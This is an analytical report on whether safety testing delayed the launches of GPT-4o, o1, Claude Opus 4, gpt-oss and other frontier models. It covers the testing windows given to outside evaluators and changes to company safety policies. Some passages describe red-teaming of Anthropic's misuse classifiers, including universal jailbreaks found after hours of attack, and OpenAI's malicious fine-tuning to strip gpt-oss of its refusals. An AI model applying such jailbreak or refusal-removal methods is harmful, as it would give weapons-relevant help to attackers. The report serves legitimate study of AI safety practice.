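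OpenAI began a small trial of the voice mode at the end of July and opened it to Plus subscribers more widely in September. Its three reasons for the delay don't apply equally to these two stages. Refusals and user experience explain the delay from June to July better than a shortage of capacity does, because a small trial group doesn't need servers for millions of people. Capacity could well explain why everyone else had to wait until the autumn. Safety may have set the date of the trial, but the record doesn't show whether the work on refusals or on user experience took longer.

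### Which requirement came last

The text version's safety tests finished last, some of them after the release, but they didn't determine the date. OpenAI chose 13 May to be one day ahead of Google, and would have launched then even if the team had needed only three days for testing instead of nine. It valued the publicity enough to accept a preliminary safety assessment.

OpenAI had a reasonable defence for fitting the tests into a week. GPT-4o was about as good as GPT-4 Turbo at English text and code, and people had been using GPT-4 Turbo for months, so a week of tests for catastrophic risk may have been enough for the text version. Voice was new, and OpenAI held it back. Doing so did little harm to the launch, since a demonstration was enough to compete with Google for attention. This makes the launch look less reckless, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have stopped it if the tests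 had gone badly.

Faster safety work would therefore have made the May launch safer, but not earlier. Suppose one round of testing, fixing and retesting takes four days. The team can then complete two rounds in nine days. If better tools cut a round to a day and a half, the team can complete six and fix problems it would otherwise have released. By contrast, a quicker fix for the refusals might have brought the voice trial forward by up to a month, provided the user experience was also ready.

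Faster tests will continue to benefit a fixed-date launch only if managers keep all nine days for testing. Managers may instead decide that faster tests need less time and shorten the next model's schedule.

### Less time for later models

OpenAI's next big launch, on 12 September 2024, followed a similar course. This was a preview of o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman had pushed for release almost as soon as training ended, because he wanted to impress investors in a funding round. Many teams objected that o1 wasn't ready, and the post-training team was still refining it weeks after the launch. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, said in a statement that the release showed rigorous evaluation. The objections concerned erratic performance as well as safety, so Altman was also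 overriding concerns about whether the product was ready.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. The report drew on eight sources, some of them staff and some outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). The newspaper reported six months of testing for GPT-4 and days for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. Some testers had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, and one current tester called this reckless. The report also said that testers had found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months, which helps explain the worry.

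Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, responded on the record that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well, and OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. OpenAI also said the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models, but a former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the final models. Automation can shorten tests made up of thousands of questions with known answers. It helps less when testers don't yet know what to ask, as when they found GPT-4's late surprises.

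Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4 also overstates the drop in testing time, because GPT-4's six months included product work as well as tests. A fair comparison would count the days between each model's final version and its launch, but OpenAI has not published that number for either.

Documentation didn't delay launches in this period either. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025, and paying subscribers could use it immediately. The model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, followed about three weeks later. Google called the March version experimental and said it had tested it before release. The card came out before general availability in June, but by June the public had been using the model for months. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no safety report. Its reason, according to AINews' *Tests Suggest OpenAI’s GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than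 GPT-4o*, was that the model wasn't a frontier model. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, but outsiders can't check the tests before the public starts using the model.

### How long outside evaluators get now

System cards and evaluators' reports sometimes state how much time an outside group had to test a model. miclchen collected these figures up to April 2026 in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list may contain errors. It also omits cases where nobody disclosed the time.

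| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
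| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most serious risks. Only GPT-5's testing period comes close to that. Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

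The figures don't show a steady decline, since METR had only six days with o1-preview in 2024. But some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). The number of days can also overstate how much testing takes place, because evaluators often share one connection to the model with a cap on use, and they reach the cap before they can run large tests. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blames the voluntary arrangement, because evaluators who depend on a company's permission have to stay on good terms with it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, thinks the period before launch no longer matters most, since a dangerous model could already do harm during training or internal tests.

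The United States government has asked for more time than most of these groups got. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days, and that the order creates no licence or clearance requirement. Even so, the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

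In April 2025, Adler proposed a minimum testing period for frontier models so that a company wouldn't fall behind by being careful. If every developer had to wait a fixed number of days after handing over a finished model, none could launch earlier by rushing the tests or running them more efficiently. Testers could use any days they saved to look for more problems.

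## Claude Opus 4, 2025: a release under written safety rules

OpenAI had a written safety framework when it launched GPT-4o, but insiders say the company set the launch date before it had the test results. A framework can hold back a release only if the company decides in advance which results would stop the release and what it must then build before going ahead. Anthropic tried to do this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023. The policy had its first serious test on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model.

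### How the policy was meant to hold a release

Anthropic sets capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model much more dangerous to sell, and ties each one to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the threshold that mattered for Opus 4, which is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Until May 2025, Anthropic had released all its models under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding it against opportunistic theft. A model that crosses the weapons threshold needs the stricter ASL-3.

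Anthropic said on the day of the release that a model also needs the higher safety level if the company hasn't yet shown that the model is far enough below the threshold. An inconclusive test therefore has the same effect on the release as a bad one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that testers examined versions of Opus 4 from several points in training, including some not trained to refuse harmful requests, as well as the final candidate for release. Different versions did best on different tests, so Anthropic judged the model by the highest score any version reached. The Frontier Red Team wrote up the results, and a separate internal team looked for weaknesses in its report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then chose the safety level. Before the release, Anthropic had to verify that the safeguards for that level were in place.

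Outside experts took part in the testing but had no power to stop the release. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, points out that Anthropic judged its own compliance, and that the only outside penalty for breaking the policy was possible damage to its reputation.

ASL-3 consists of a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. To meet it, Anthropic has to map the likely threats, build several layers of defence, have people attack them, and show that it can find and repair failures quickly. It also has to monitor how people use the model, vet any customer who gets a less restricted version, and apply the safeguards on its partners' platforms. The policy doesn't set a number of hours for the attacks or a passing score.

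The security standard protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters that someone would need to run a copy without any filters. Anthropic added more than 100 controls, including requiring a second person to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The release of Opus 4 therefore depended on both the security engineers and the people building the filters, and either group could have delayed it.

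### Three months of preparation

According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025), senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Dario Amodei in mid-February that, without the right safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone create a biological weapon. The model, the one before Claude Opus 4, was days from release. Anthropic concluded that it was far enough below the threshold and released it under ASL-2. But the model had improved on some tests related to biological weapons, and the company expected a successor to come close to the threshold soon.

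After that launch, Anthropic decided to give its next top model the ASL-3 safeguards even if it hadn't established that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards ready before the policy required them, and it expected the first version to need debugging.

Opus 4 did turn out to be more worrying. It was clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at tasks related to acquiring viruses, and several outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic also ran trials to measure how much an unrestricted model helped novices with tasks related to biological weapons. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Perrigo that Opus 4 helped significantly more than Google search or earlier models.

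These results still didn't show whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic noted that determining this takes longer the closer a model comes to a threshold. The company released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution and said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed they were unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that came out the same day, stayed under ASL-2.

### The classifiers Anthropic had already built

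The main new safeguard was a pair of misuse classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the method in January, four months before the launch. It was designed to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. Anthropic expects an amateur would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months to make a weapon, so one leaked answer matters much less than a universal jailbreak.

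The researchers began by writing a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemistry, it allows explaining the properties of household chemicals but not helping someone acquire or purify restricted ones. A language model without refusal training then generated many requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers added variety by translating and rewording these examples and disguising some as an attacker might. They also mixed in harmless material so that the classifiers wouldn't block too much.

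One of the two classifiers checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each word or part of a word how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if that estimate gets too high. To cover a new danger, the researchers can revise the constitution and generate new training data, so Anthropic didn't have to invent a method for biology in the spring of 2025.

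Anthropic tested several versions, and each result applies only to the version in its row:

| Version | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic invited 405 people, who spent over 3,000 estimated hours on ten forbidden questions | Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unrestricted model gives |
| Later version for chemical weapons | Automated jailbreak attempts | Refused over 95%, against 14% without classifiers |
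| Same later version | Cost in normal use | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing cost by 23.7% |
| Chemical weapons version in a public challenge | Eight forbidden questions | Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight |
| Release candidate for Opus 4 | Successful attacks from earlier outside testing | Blocked 98.3%, against 93.1% for the earlier system |

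The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack partly because it was so strict, and it refused many more harmless requests than the later versions. The paper tested the version with an acceptable refusal rate only against automated attacks, so the best-known safety result and the low refusal rate belong to different systems.

The classifiers on Opus 4 were smaller than the earlier versions, were tuned to block fewer harmless requests, and at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that they might be less robust than the earlier tests implied. To check, Anthropic paid outsiders before the launch to attack the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Perrigo, they had found one universal jailbreak by the release. Anthropic fixed the flaw and paid the finder $25,000.

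Anthropic could make many such repairs quickly. It could generate variations on a new attack, train a new classifier on them in 30 to 40 minutes and test it in an hour or two, though deploying it could take days. When it tried this on old red-teaming data, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. A weakness found in mid-May therefore didn't have to delay the launch unless it required a new kind of defence, which Anthropic expected to take weeks or months.

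The extra computing was a different problem, since it takes chips away from serving customers. Sharma and colleagues considered the 23.7% overhead practical. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) said the costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the earlier system. Some Anthropic researchers worked on both papers.

The new system first screens every conversation with a check that needs very little extra compute because it reuses calculations the model has already made. It sends only suspicious conversations to a classifier that uses more compute. The system flagged 0.05% of normal traffic, and over 1,700 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak. It used more than 40 times less compute than a baseline classifier, which used about 50% more than the 2025 design, so the reduction from that design was roughly 27-fold. Reductions like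 this can bring a release forward when chip supply limits the release date, even if the safety team was already ready.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that attackers could break a system of the older design, which protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After an average of 27 hours' work, the attackers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every test question in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. ASL-3 made such attacks slow and difficult, and Anthropic relied on monitoring and quick repairs to limit the damage from those that succeeded.

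### Did the safeguards finish last?

Anthropic released the model on 22 May. It was still finalising the safety measures earlier that month, when Kaplan told Perrigo, "We really don’t want to impact customers." The measures were therefore ready at most three weeks before the release, and may not have been finished until that day.

The conference is the main rival explanation for the date. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic unveiled Opus 4 at its first developer conference, and companies have to book such events well ahead. Anthropic may have had the model ready earlier and held it for the conference. Alternatively, it may have chosen a date by which it thought the safeguards could be ready, in which case safety influenced the schedule without causing a visible delay.

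Sonnet 4 didn't need ASL-3, so Anthropic could have released it alone if the safeguards had held up Opus 4 for long. Anthropic released the two models together, which fits better with a date set by the conference or by the models' own progress than with a delay for safeguards. But companies like to launch a family of models at once, so Sonnet 4 may have waited for Opus 4.

On balance, Anthropic probably finished the safeguards just in time, and the rule caused little or no delay. The safeguards still made a difference to the release. Under the policy, Anthropic could satisfy the safety requirement either by showing that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold or by completing ASL-3:

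$$T_{\text{safety}} = \min\left(T_{\text{cleared}},\ T_{\text{safeguards}}\right)$$

Here $T_{\text{cleared}}$ is the day the tests clear the model, which never arrives if the model is dangerous. Anthropic hadn't cleared Opus 4 by 22 May, so under its own rule it could not have released the model that day without the finished safeguards, although it called their use a precaution.

The early start may have saved several weeks. Suppose the safeguards took eleven weeks to build, from the end of February to 16 May. If Anthropic had started on 1 April, after a worrying result from an early version of Opus 4, it would have finished on 17 June and released the model 26 days late. The eleven weeks and the April start are invented, but they show why a list of delayed models understates the effect of safety work, since it leaves out models whose safeguards were ready in time.

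Anthropic had argued that the policy would have this effect. A company that can't sell a model without safeguards has a commercial reason to build them early, because otherwise it loses customers. By May 2025 Anthropic's sales of Claude were running at over $2 billion a year, so it had a strong incentive to finish the safeguards on time.

This makes Opus 4 the clearest early candidate for a model that safety work allowed a company to release. Confirming it would require knowing when the Responsible Scaling Officer accepted the safeguards and when the model, the product and the chips were ready. Planning documents from March could show whether the launch had slipped.

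The most valuable evidence would be an internal document committing Anthropic to take Opus 4 off the conference programme if an attacker broke the classifiers on, say, 15 May and the company couldn't repair them. Such a plan would show that the safety rule could delay a release. Without one, the claim that Opus 4 couldn't have come out without its safeguards depends on the assumption that Anthropic would have followed its own policy when doing so was expensive.

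### Changing the rule instead of meeting it

Version 2.2 of that policy took effect on 14 May, eight days before the launch. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by "sophisticated insiders", who are employees with access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request it for a limited time.

The change was arguably reasonable. Protecting anything from the people who have to work with it is very hard, and the original standard may have promised more than any company of Anthropic's size could deliver. But the timing of the change makes the release harder to interpret. If Anthropic could already meet the earlier wording, the edit did not affect the date. If it couldn't, the release went ahead on 22 May because Anthropic removed the requirement, not because it completed the security work.

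Anthropic also had to interpret the deployment standard. It acknowledged that "robust" could mean protection against every path to harm, or safeguards that work 100% of the time. It rejected those readings because it thought they would impose burdens out of proportion to their benefits, and required only significant obstacles on the most likely paths. It expected that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. A stricter reading might have delayed the release by months.

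### What happens when a competitor doesn't wait

Five weeks before the Opus 4 launch, OpenAI added its clause on adjusting safety requirements if a rival releases a model less carefully. The argument for such a clause is that a second dangerous model adds less risk when people can already get the same help from the first. A company that holds its model back would then lose customers without making the public much safer.

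Fortune cited several critics, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. The main problem with the clause is that it can let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's limits how far it can lower its requirements in one step. But if it did lower them, other companies could cite its release as a reason to lower theirs.

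OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in that revision and left it to its rules on model behaviour and political campaigning. Persuasion was the area where GPT-4o's rating had been disputed. So a company can remove an obstacle to a future launch by changing what it measures, without waiting for a competitor to act.

Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it adopted version 3.0 of its policy and dropped a pledge made in the first version. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, that pledge had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

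Anthropic said the industry hadn't reached the agreement on risks that the company had hoped for. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes Anthropic's argument that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Kaplan told TIME, as quoted by The Next Web, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reports that a board member defended the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

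Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with a published safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and it provides for outside review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. The Next Web reads the new policy as a commitment to match competitors' safety efforts, but not to exceed them.

PC Gamer described the decision as ditching the company's core commitment. Nine months earlier, Perrigo had reported in his article on Opus 4 that critics expected companies to abandon these policies when they mattered most. Anthropic's argument is partly persuasive, since a pause by one company doesn't stop the others and may lose it the influence it hopes to use for safety. But competitors were also moving ahead in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. The pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when waiting put Anthropic at a disadvantage, yet Anthropic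 gave it up because the disadvantage of waiting alone had grown too large. In the terms of the CSET study of costly signals, the public commitment had limited Anthropic's options less than it appeared to.

Under the old policy, outsiders could argue that Opus 4 would have had to wait if its safeguards had been late. That argument is much weaker for a model released under version 3.0, because Anthropic can weigh the safeguards against what its competitors are doing. The exact version also matters, since the changelog in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions in the four and a half months after version 3.0. Even after giving up the general pledge to pause, Anthropic held back models for safety reasons later that year, including one hold tied to its misuse classifiers.

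## OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025: a delay for extra safety tests

Anthropic planned to keep repairing Claude Opus 4's safeguards after launch, which a developer can do only while people use the model through a service it controls. In the same months, OpenAI was preparing an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone could download and run on their own hardware. OpenAI meant to release the model by the end of June 2025, postponed it twice, and released it on 5 August as gpt-oss. Altman cited safety for the second delay but gave a different reason for the first.

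### Two delays with different reasons

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March | Altman announces the model for "the coming months" |
| 10 June | Altman postpones it from June to "later this summer" |
| 11 July | Altman postpones it again, a week before the planned launch |
| 11 July | The Chinese company Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2, a rival open-weight model |
| 17 July | OpenAI publishes the system card for ChatGPT agent, which it hosts itself |
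| 5 August | OpenAI releases gpt-oss in two sizes |

OpenAI planned extra safety work from the start. In the March post, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years* (2025), Altman promised to test the model under the company's safety framework and to do "extra work" because people would modify it after release. So OpenAI didn't invent the extra tests in July to excuse a late model. But by then it had known about the work for more than three months, and it hasn't explained why the tests weren't finished.

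Altman's June post announcing the first delay doesn't mention safety. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model*, he wrote that "our research team did something unexpected and quite amazing" and that the result needed a bit longer, but he didn't say what the team had done. A less flattering reading is that the model wasn't good enough yet. TechCrunch's *OpenAI seeks to make its upcoming ‘open’ AI model best-in-class* (2025) had reported on 23 April that development was at a very early stage, which left about two months for a June release. On either reading, the first delay was about capability.

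In July, Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned to launch the model the following week but needed "time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" (quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). He didn't name the areas, and he said OpenAI didn't yet know how long the work would take. His stated reason for being careful with this model in particular was that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back."

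### Why downloaded weights change the decision

A developer that hosts its model can respond to problems after launch by retraining the model, adding a classifier, banning an account or switching the model off. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it would have none of these options with gpt-oss. Attackers could retrain their copies to stop refusing requests, and OpenAI could not add safeguards to those copies or revoke access to them.

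OpenAI usually deals with risks it can't foresee by releasing models gradually and learning from how people use them. It defended this approach in a comment to a United States government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, arguing that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". Releasing a model's weights undermines the approach, because OpenAI can still learn from users but can apply the lessons only to its next model.

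A simple calculation shows how much more a test before launch can be worth. Suppose a model has a flaw that causes harm at a rate *h* per week, and the developer notices it soon after launch. If the developer hosts the model and needs *r* weeks for a repair, the total harm is *hr*. If the weights are public, the harm continues for the *L* weeks that people go on using the model, and the total is *hL*. A test that would have caught the flaw before launch therefore prevents more harm for the open model by a factor of

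$$\frac{hL}{hr} = \frac{L}{r}$$

If a repair takes two weeks and a model stays useful for two years, the factor is 52. These numbers are invented, and *h* would be small for both models if people could already get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Still, a company could reasonably refuse to delay a hosted model for a particular test but delay an open one several weeks for the same test.

Because an open-weight release can't be reversed, OpenAI could also hardly use one of the two routes to release that Anthropic had with Opus 4, which was to build stronger safeguards. OpenAI found that a little extra training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without making the model less capable. It had also filtered hazardous material out of the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model whose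 biology data hadn't been cut in the same way.

OpenAI therefore had to show that gpt-oss wasn't dangerous enough to matter even without its safeguards. That same month, it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability but could release it with safeguards and keep them in place because it ran the service. By July 2026, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, both OpenAI and Google offered open-weight models but kept their most capable systems on services they controlled. Commercial interest would also lead them to do this.

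### The worst-case study

On the day of the release, OpenAI published the study it had used to judge this risk, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

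The researchers took a near-final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and first trained it to stop refusing requests. They then made one version that specialised in biology and could search the web, and another that specialised in hacking exercises. They didn't try to maximise the model's ability in AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's framework, because they thought it was too far from the threshold for extra training to matter.

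OpenAI compared the results with those of its hosted model o3, which it had rated below High. For biology, it also compared them with those of three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Result for the maliciously trained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | One point above o3 and about level with Kimi K2 |
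| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Below o3 and human experts, slightly above DeepSeek |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Below o3 and strong human experts, above the other open-weight models |
| Four biology tests by SecureBio, on average | Similar to o3, and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek |
| Professional-level hacking exercises | 3 percentage points below o3 |
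| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | 0%, like every other model tested |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but wouldn't significantly advance them. The comparison probably overstates how far gpt-oss was ahead of its open rivals, because the researchers gave malicious training only to their own model. It may also understate what an attacker could eventually do with gpt-oss. The researchers acknowledged that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, and that an attacker might gain more by teaching the model the material OpenAI had filtered out.

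They also warned against judging each open model only by how much it adds to the last one, because a series of releases could reach the High level in small steps.

### What the study decided

OpenAI was careful not to claim that a particular score decided the release. The paper says the results "contributed to our decision to release the model", and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) uses the word "informed". The company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the maliciously trained model didn't reach High in biology or cybersecurity. A High rating would have been very awkward, since nobody knew how to attach the necessary safeguards to public weights.

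Outsiders can't check how close the decision was. METR (2025), one of three outside reviewers of the method, asked OpenAI for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it used a "holistic process" that included test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it had registered them. A threshold fixed in advance would make the safety tests a real condition for release, unless OpenAI could reinterpret it after seeing the results.

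The review changed the tests. Together, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It added training data on debugging laboratory protocols, because o3 had passed the expert level on three of four biology tests and protocol errors were the remaining weakness. It also built a new test from procedures scientists used but never published, so that a model couldn't have seen the answers online. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six most urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, the request for criteria.

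METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, which suggests that it had a schedule in mind. If those days began on Monday 14 July, they ended on 31 July, three working days before the release. But METR doesn't date the review, which may have begun in June. In that case, the limit would fit the July launch that OpenAI then abandoned.

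Part of the testing took place after 11 July, because OpenAI compared its model with Kimi K2, which wasn't public until that day. heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* connected the study with the additional tests Altman had announced. That is the natural reading, but OpenAI didn't specify in its paper, model card or launch post which tests caused the delay. Much of the work was already complete when Altman announced the July delay. SecureBio had finished its analysis before Kimi K2 came out, so the delay can't have been for the whole study.

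### Did Kimi K2 cause the delay?

Kimi K2, which had nearly a trillion parameters and impressed people with its coding, came out on the day of Altman's announcement. The timing led some people to guess that OpenAI had delayed its own model to avoid an unfavourable comparison. Gizmodo (2025) reported the theory but found no confirmation of it.

TechCrunch had reported in April 2025 that OpenAI wanted its open model to be the best of its kind. An October 2022 email, made public through Musk's lawsuit and quoted in Willison (2026), shows why this might matter commercially. In it, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a small open model before a competitor did. He thought this would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money. An open model that looked weak beside Kimi K2 would have been less useful for that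 purpose.

Aidan Clark, who led the model's development, also said an open release had to meet a high standard. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that he called the model "phenomenal" and added, "This one can't be deprecated." That remark is consistent with both safety and commercial reasons for the delay, because OpenAI can't withdraw an open model that turns out to be unsafe or disappointing.

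The SecureBio tests, which used a near-final version of gpt-oss, are better evidence. Wallace and colleagues describe that version's capabilities as similar to those of the finished model. If that description is right, OpenAI already had a model about as good as its eventual release before Kimi K2 came out, and it didn't spend the following weeks making a much stronger one. The larger gpt-oss model also has only 117 billion parameters and can run on a single high-end chip, so a few weeks of improvement wouldn't have made it a direct equivalent of Kimi K2. OpenAI could still have spent the time on smaller improvements, or waited for the attention on Kimi K2 to fade.

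Kimi K2 may even have made the release easier to justify. OpenAI was asking two safety questions: whether attackers could bring gpt-oss up to High, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. SecureBio had found that the maliciously trained gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek's model. After Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking appeared, OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that they had caught up enough for gpt-oss not to be a significant advance. A rival's launch had therefore helped settle the second question in favor of release without making gpt-oss any safer, though it wouldn't have affected the first, which didn't depend on other companies' models.

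Gizmodo also quoted a third explanation, from Yuchen Jin, who posts about AI on X. He wrote that he had heard OpenAI had found "a big issue just before release" for a reason he couldn't disclose. He didn't say whether the issue concerned safety, so it could have been dangerous answers or a software fault. The claim is secondhand and OpenAI hasn't confirmed it, but it would explain why OpenAI, which had planned its safety tests in March, discovered in the week before launch that it needed more.

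### At most about three weeks

A shortage of chips is unlikely to have determined the release date, because people who download a model use their own hardware or rent it from a hosting company. Unfinished product work is harder to rule out. OpenAI prepared the launch with more than a dozen hosting and software partners and several chip makers, any of which might have needed more time. But Altman had planned to release the model within days, so this work was probably almost finished.

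The evidence fits a wait for safety checks to be completed better than a delay to improve the model. OpenAI dropped its launch date without setting a new one, ran further safety comparisons and released the model after its safety advisers had reached a conclusion. Safety is therefore the most likely reason OpenAI held the model back in July. The evidence doesn't show whether the advisers' conclusion ended the wait. OpenAI hasn't published the date of that conclusion, and it may have had other reasons to choose early August, such as releasing the open model before GPT-5, which it also launched that month.

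OpenAI had planned to launch the model between 14 and 18 July, so the second delay lasted between 18 and 22 days. Faster safety work could have brought the release forward by at most 22 days, and by less if anything else was unfinished. The first delay, for which OpenAI gave no safety reason, had already pushed the release back by at least two weeks, counting from the end of June to the start of the planned launch week.

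## Models delayed by weak performance or scarce chips

The first gpt-oss delay was about capability, not safety. Meta and Google have postponed or dropped much more prominent models because of weak performance, according to press reports, and OpenAI and DeepSeek have delayed releases because they lacked suitable chips.

In most of these cases, better or faster safety results couldn't have brought the release forward, though a bad result could have delayed any of the models further.

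### Behemoth

In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and kept back a much larger one, Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that Meta had postponed it. People familiar with the matter said in the newswire version, Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025), that Meta had first planned to release Behemoth in April, at its first AI conference for developers. Meta moved the target to June and then, as Fortune (2025) relays, to "fall or later".

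The sources said Meta's engineers were struggling to make Behemoth significantly better, and staff wondered whether it improved on earlier versions enough to justify a release. Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model, Behemoth, says WSJ* adds that training problems had hurt its performance. Meta had publicly claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*. Both accounts could be true, because a model can beat its rivals on selected tests and still disappoint in everyday use.

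Meta had already used Behemoth to help train Scout and Maverick, so it got some value from the model without selling it. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first model of a new family, instead of Behemoth.

If the Journal's account is right, no safety result could have brought Behemoth's release forward. Meta's engineers would still have had doubts about the model even if the safety team had approved it in April 2025. The account relies on unnamed sources, but it fits well with Meta's later switch to a new model family.

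### Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google's delay was easier to see because the company had announced a release month. In May 2026 it released Gemini 3.5 Flash, the smaller and cheaper model of a new generation, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro would follow in June. Google missed that date, and in July Bloomberg reported that it was trying to improve the model, particularly at coding. 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's report that Google changed the training data in late June to improve the model's coding, "but the results were disappointing."

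Google didn't confirm any of this at the time. When it released three cheaper models on 21 July, it said 3.5 Pro was in testing, as Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) reports. On 11 August the research firm SemiAnalysis suggested that Google might have shelved the model and might start promoting Gemini 4 early to fill the gap. SemiAnalysis also read one widely used index as now placing Google eighth among AI developers, according to IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026).

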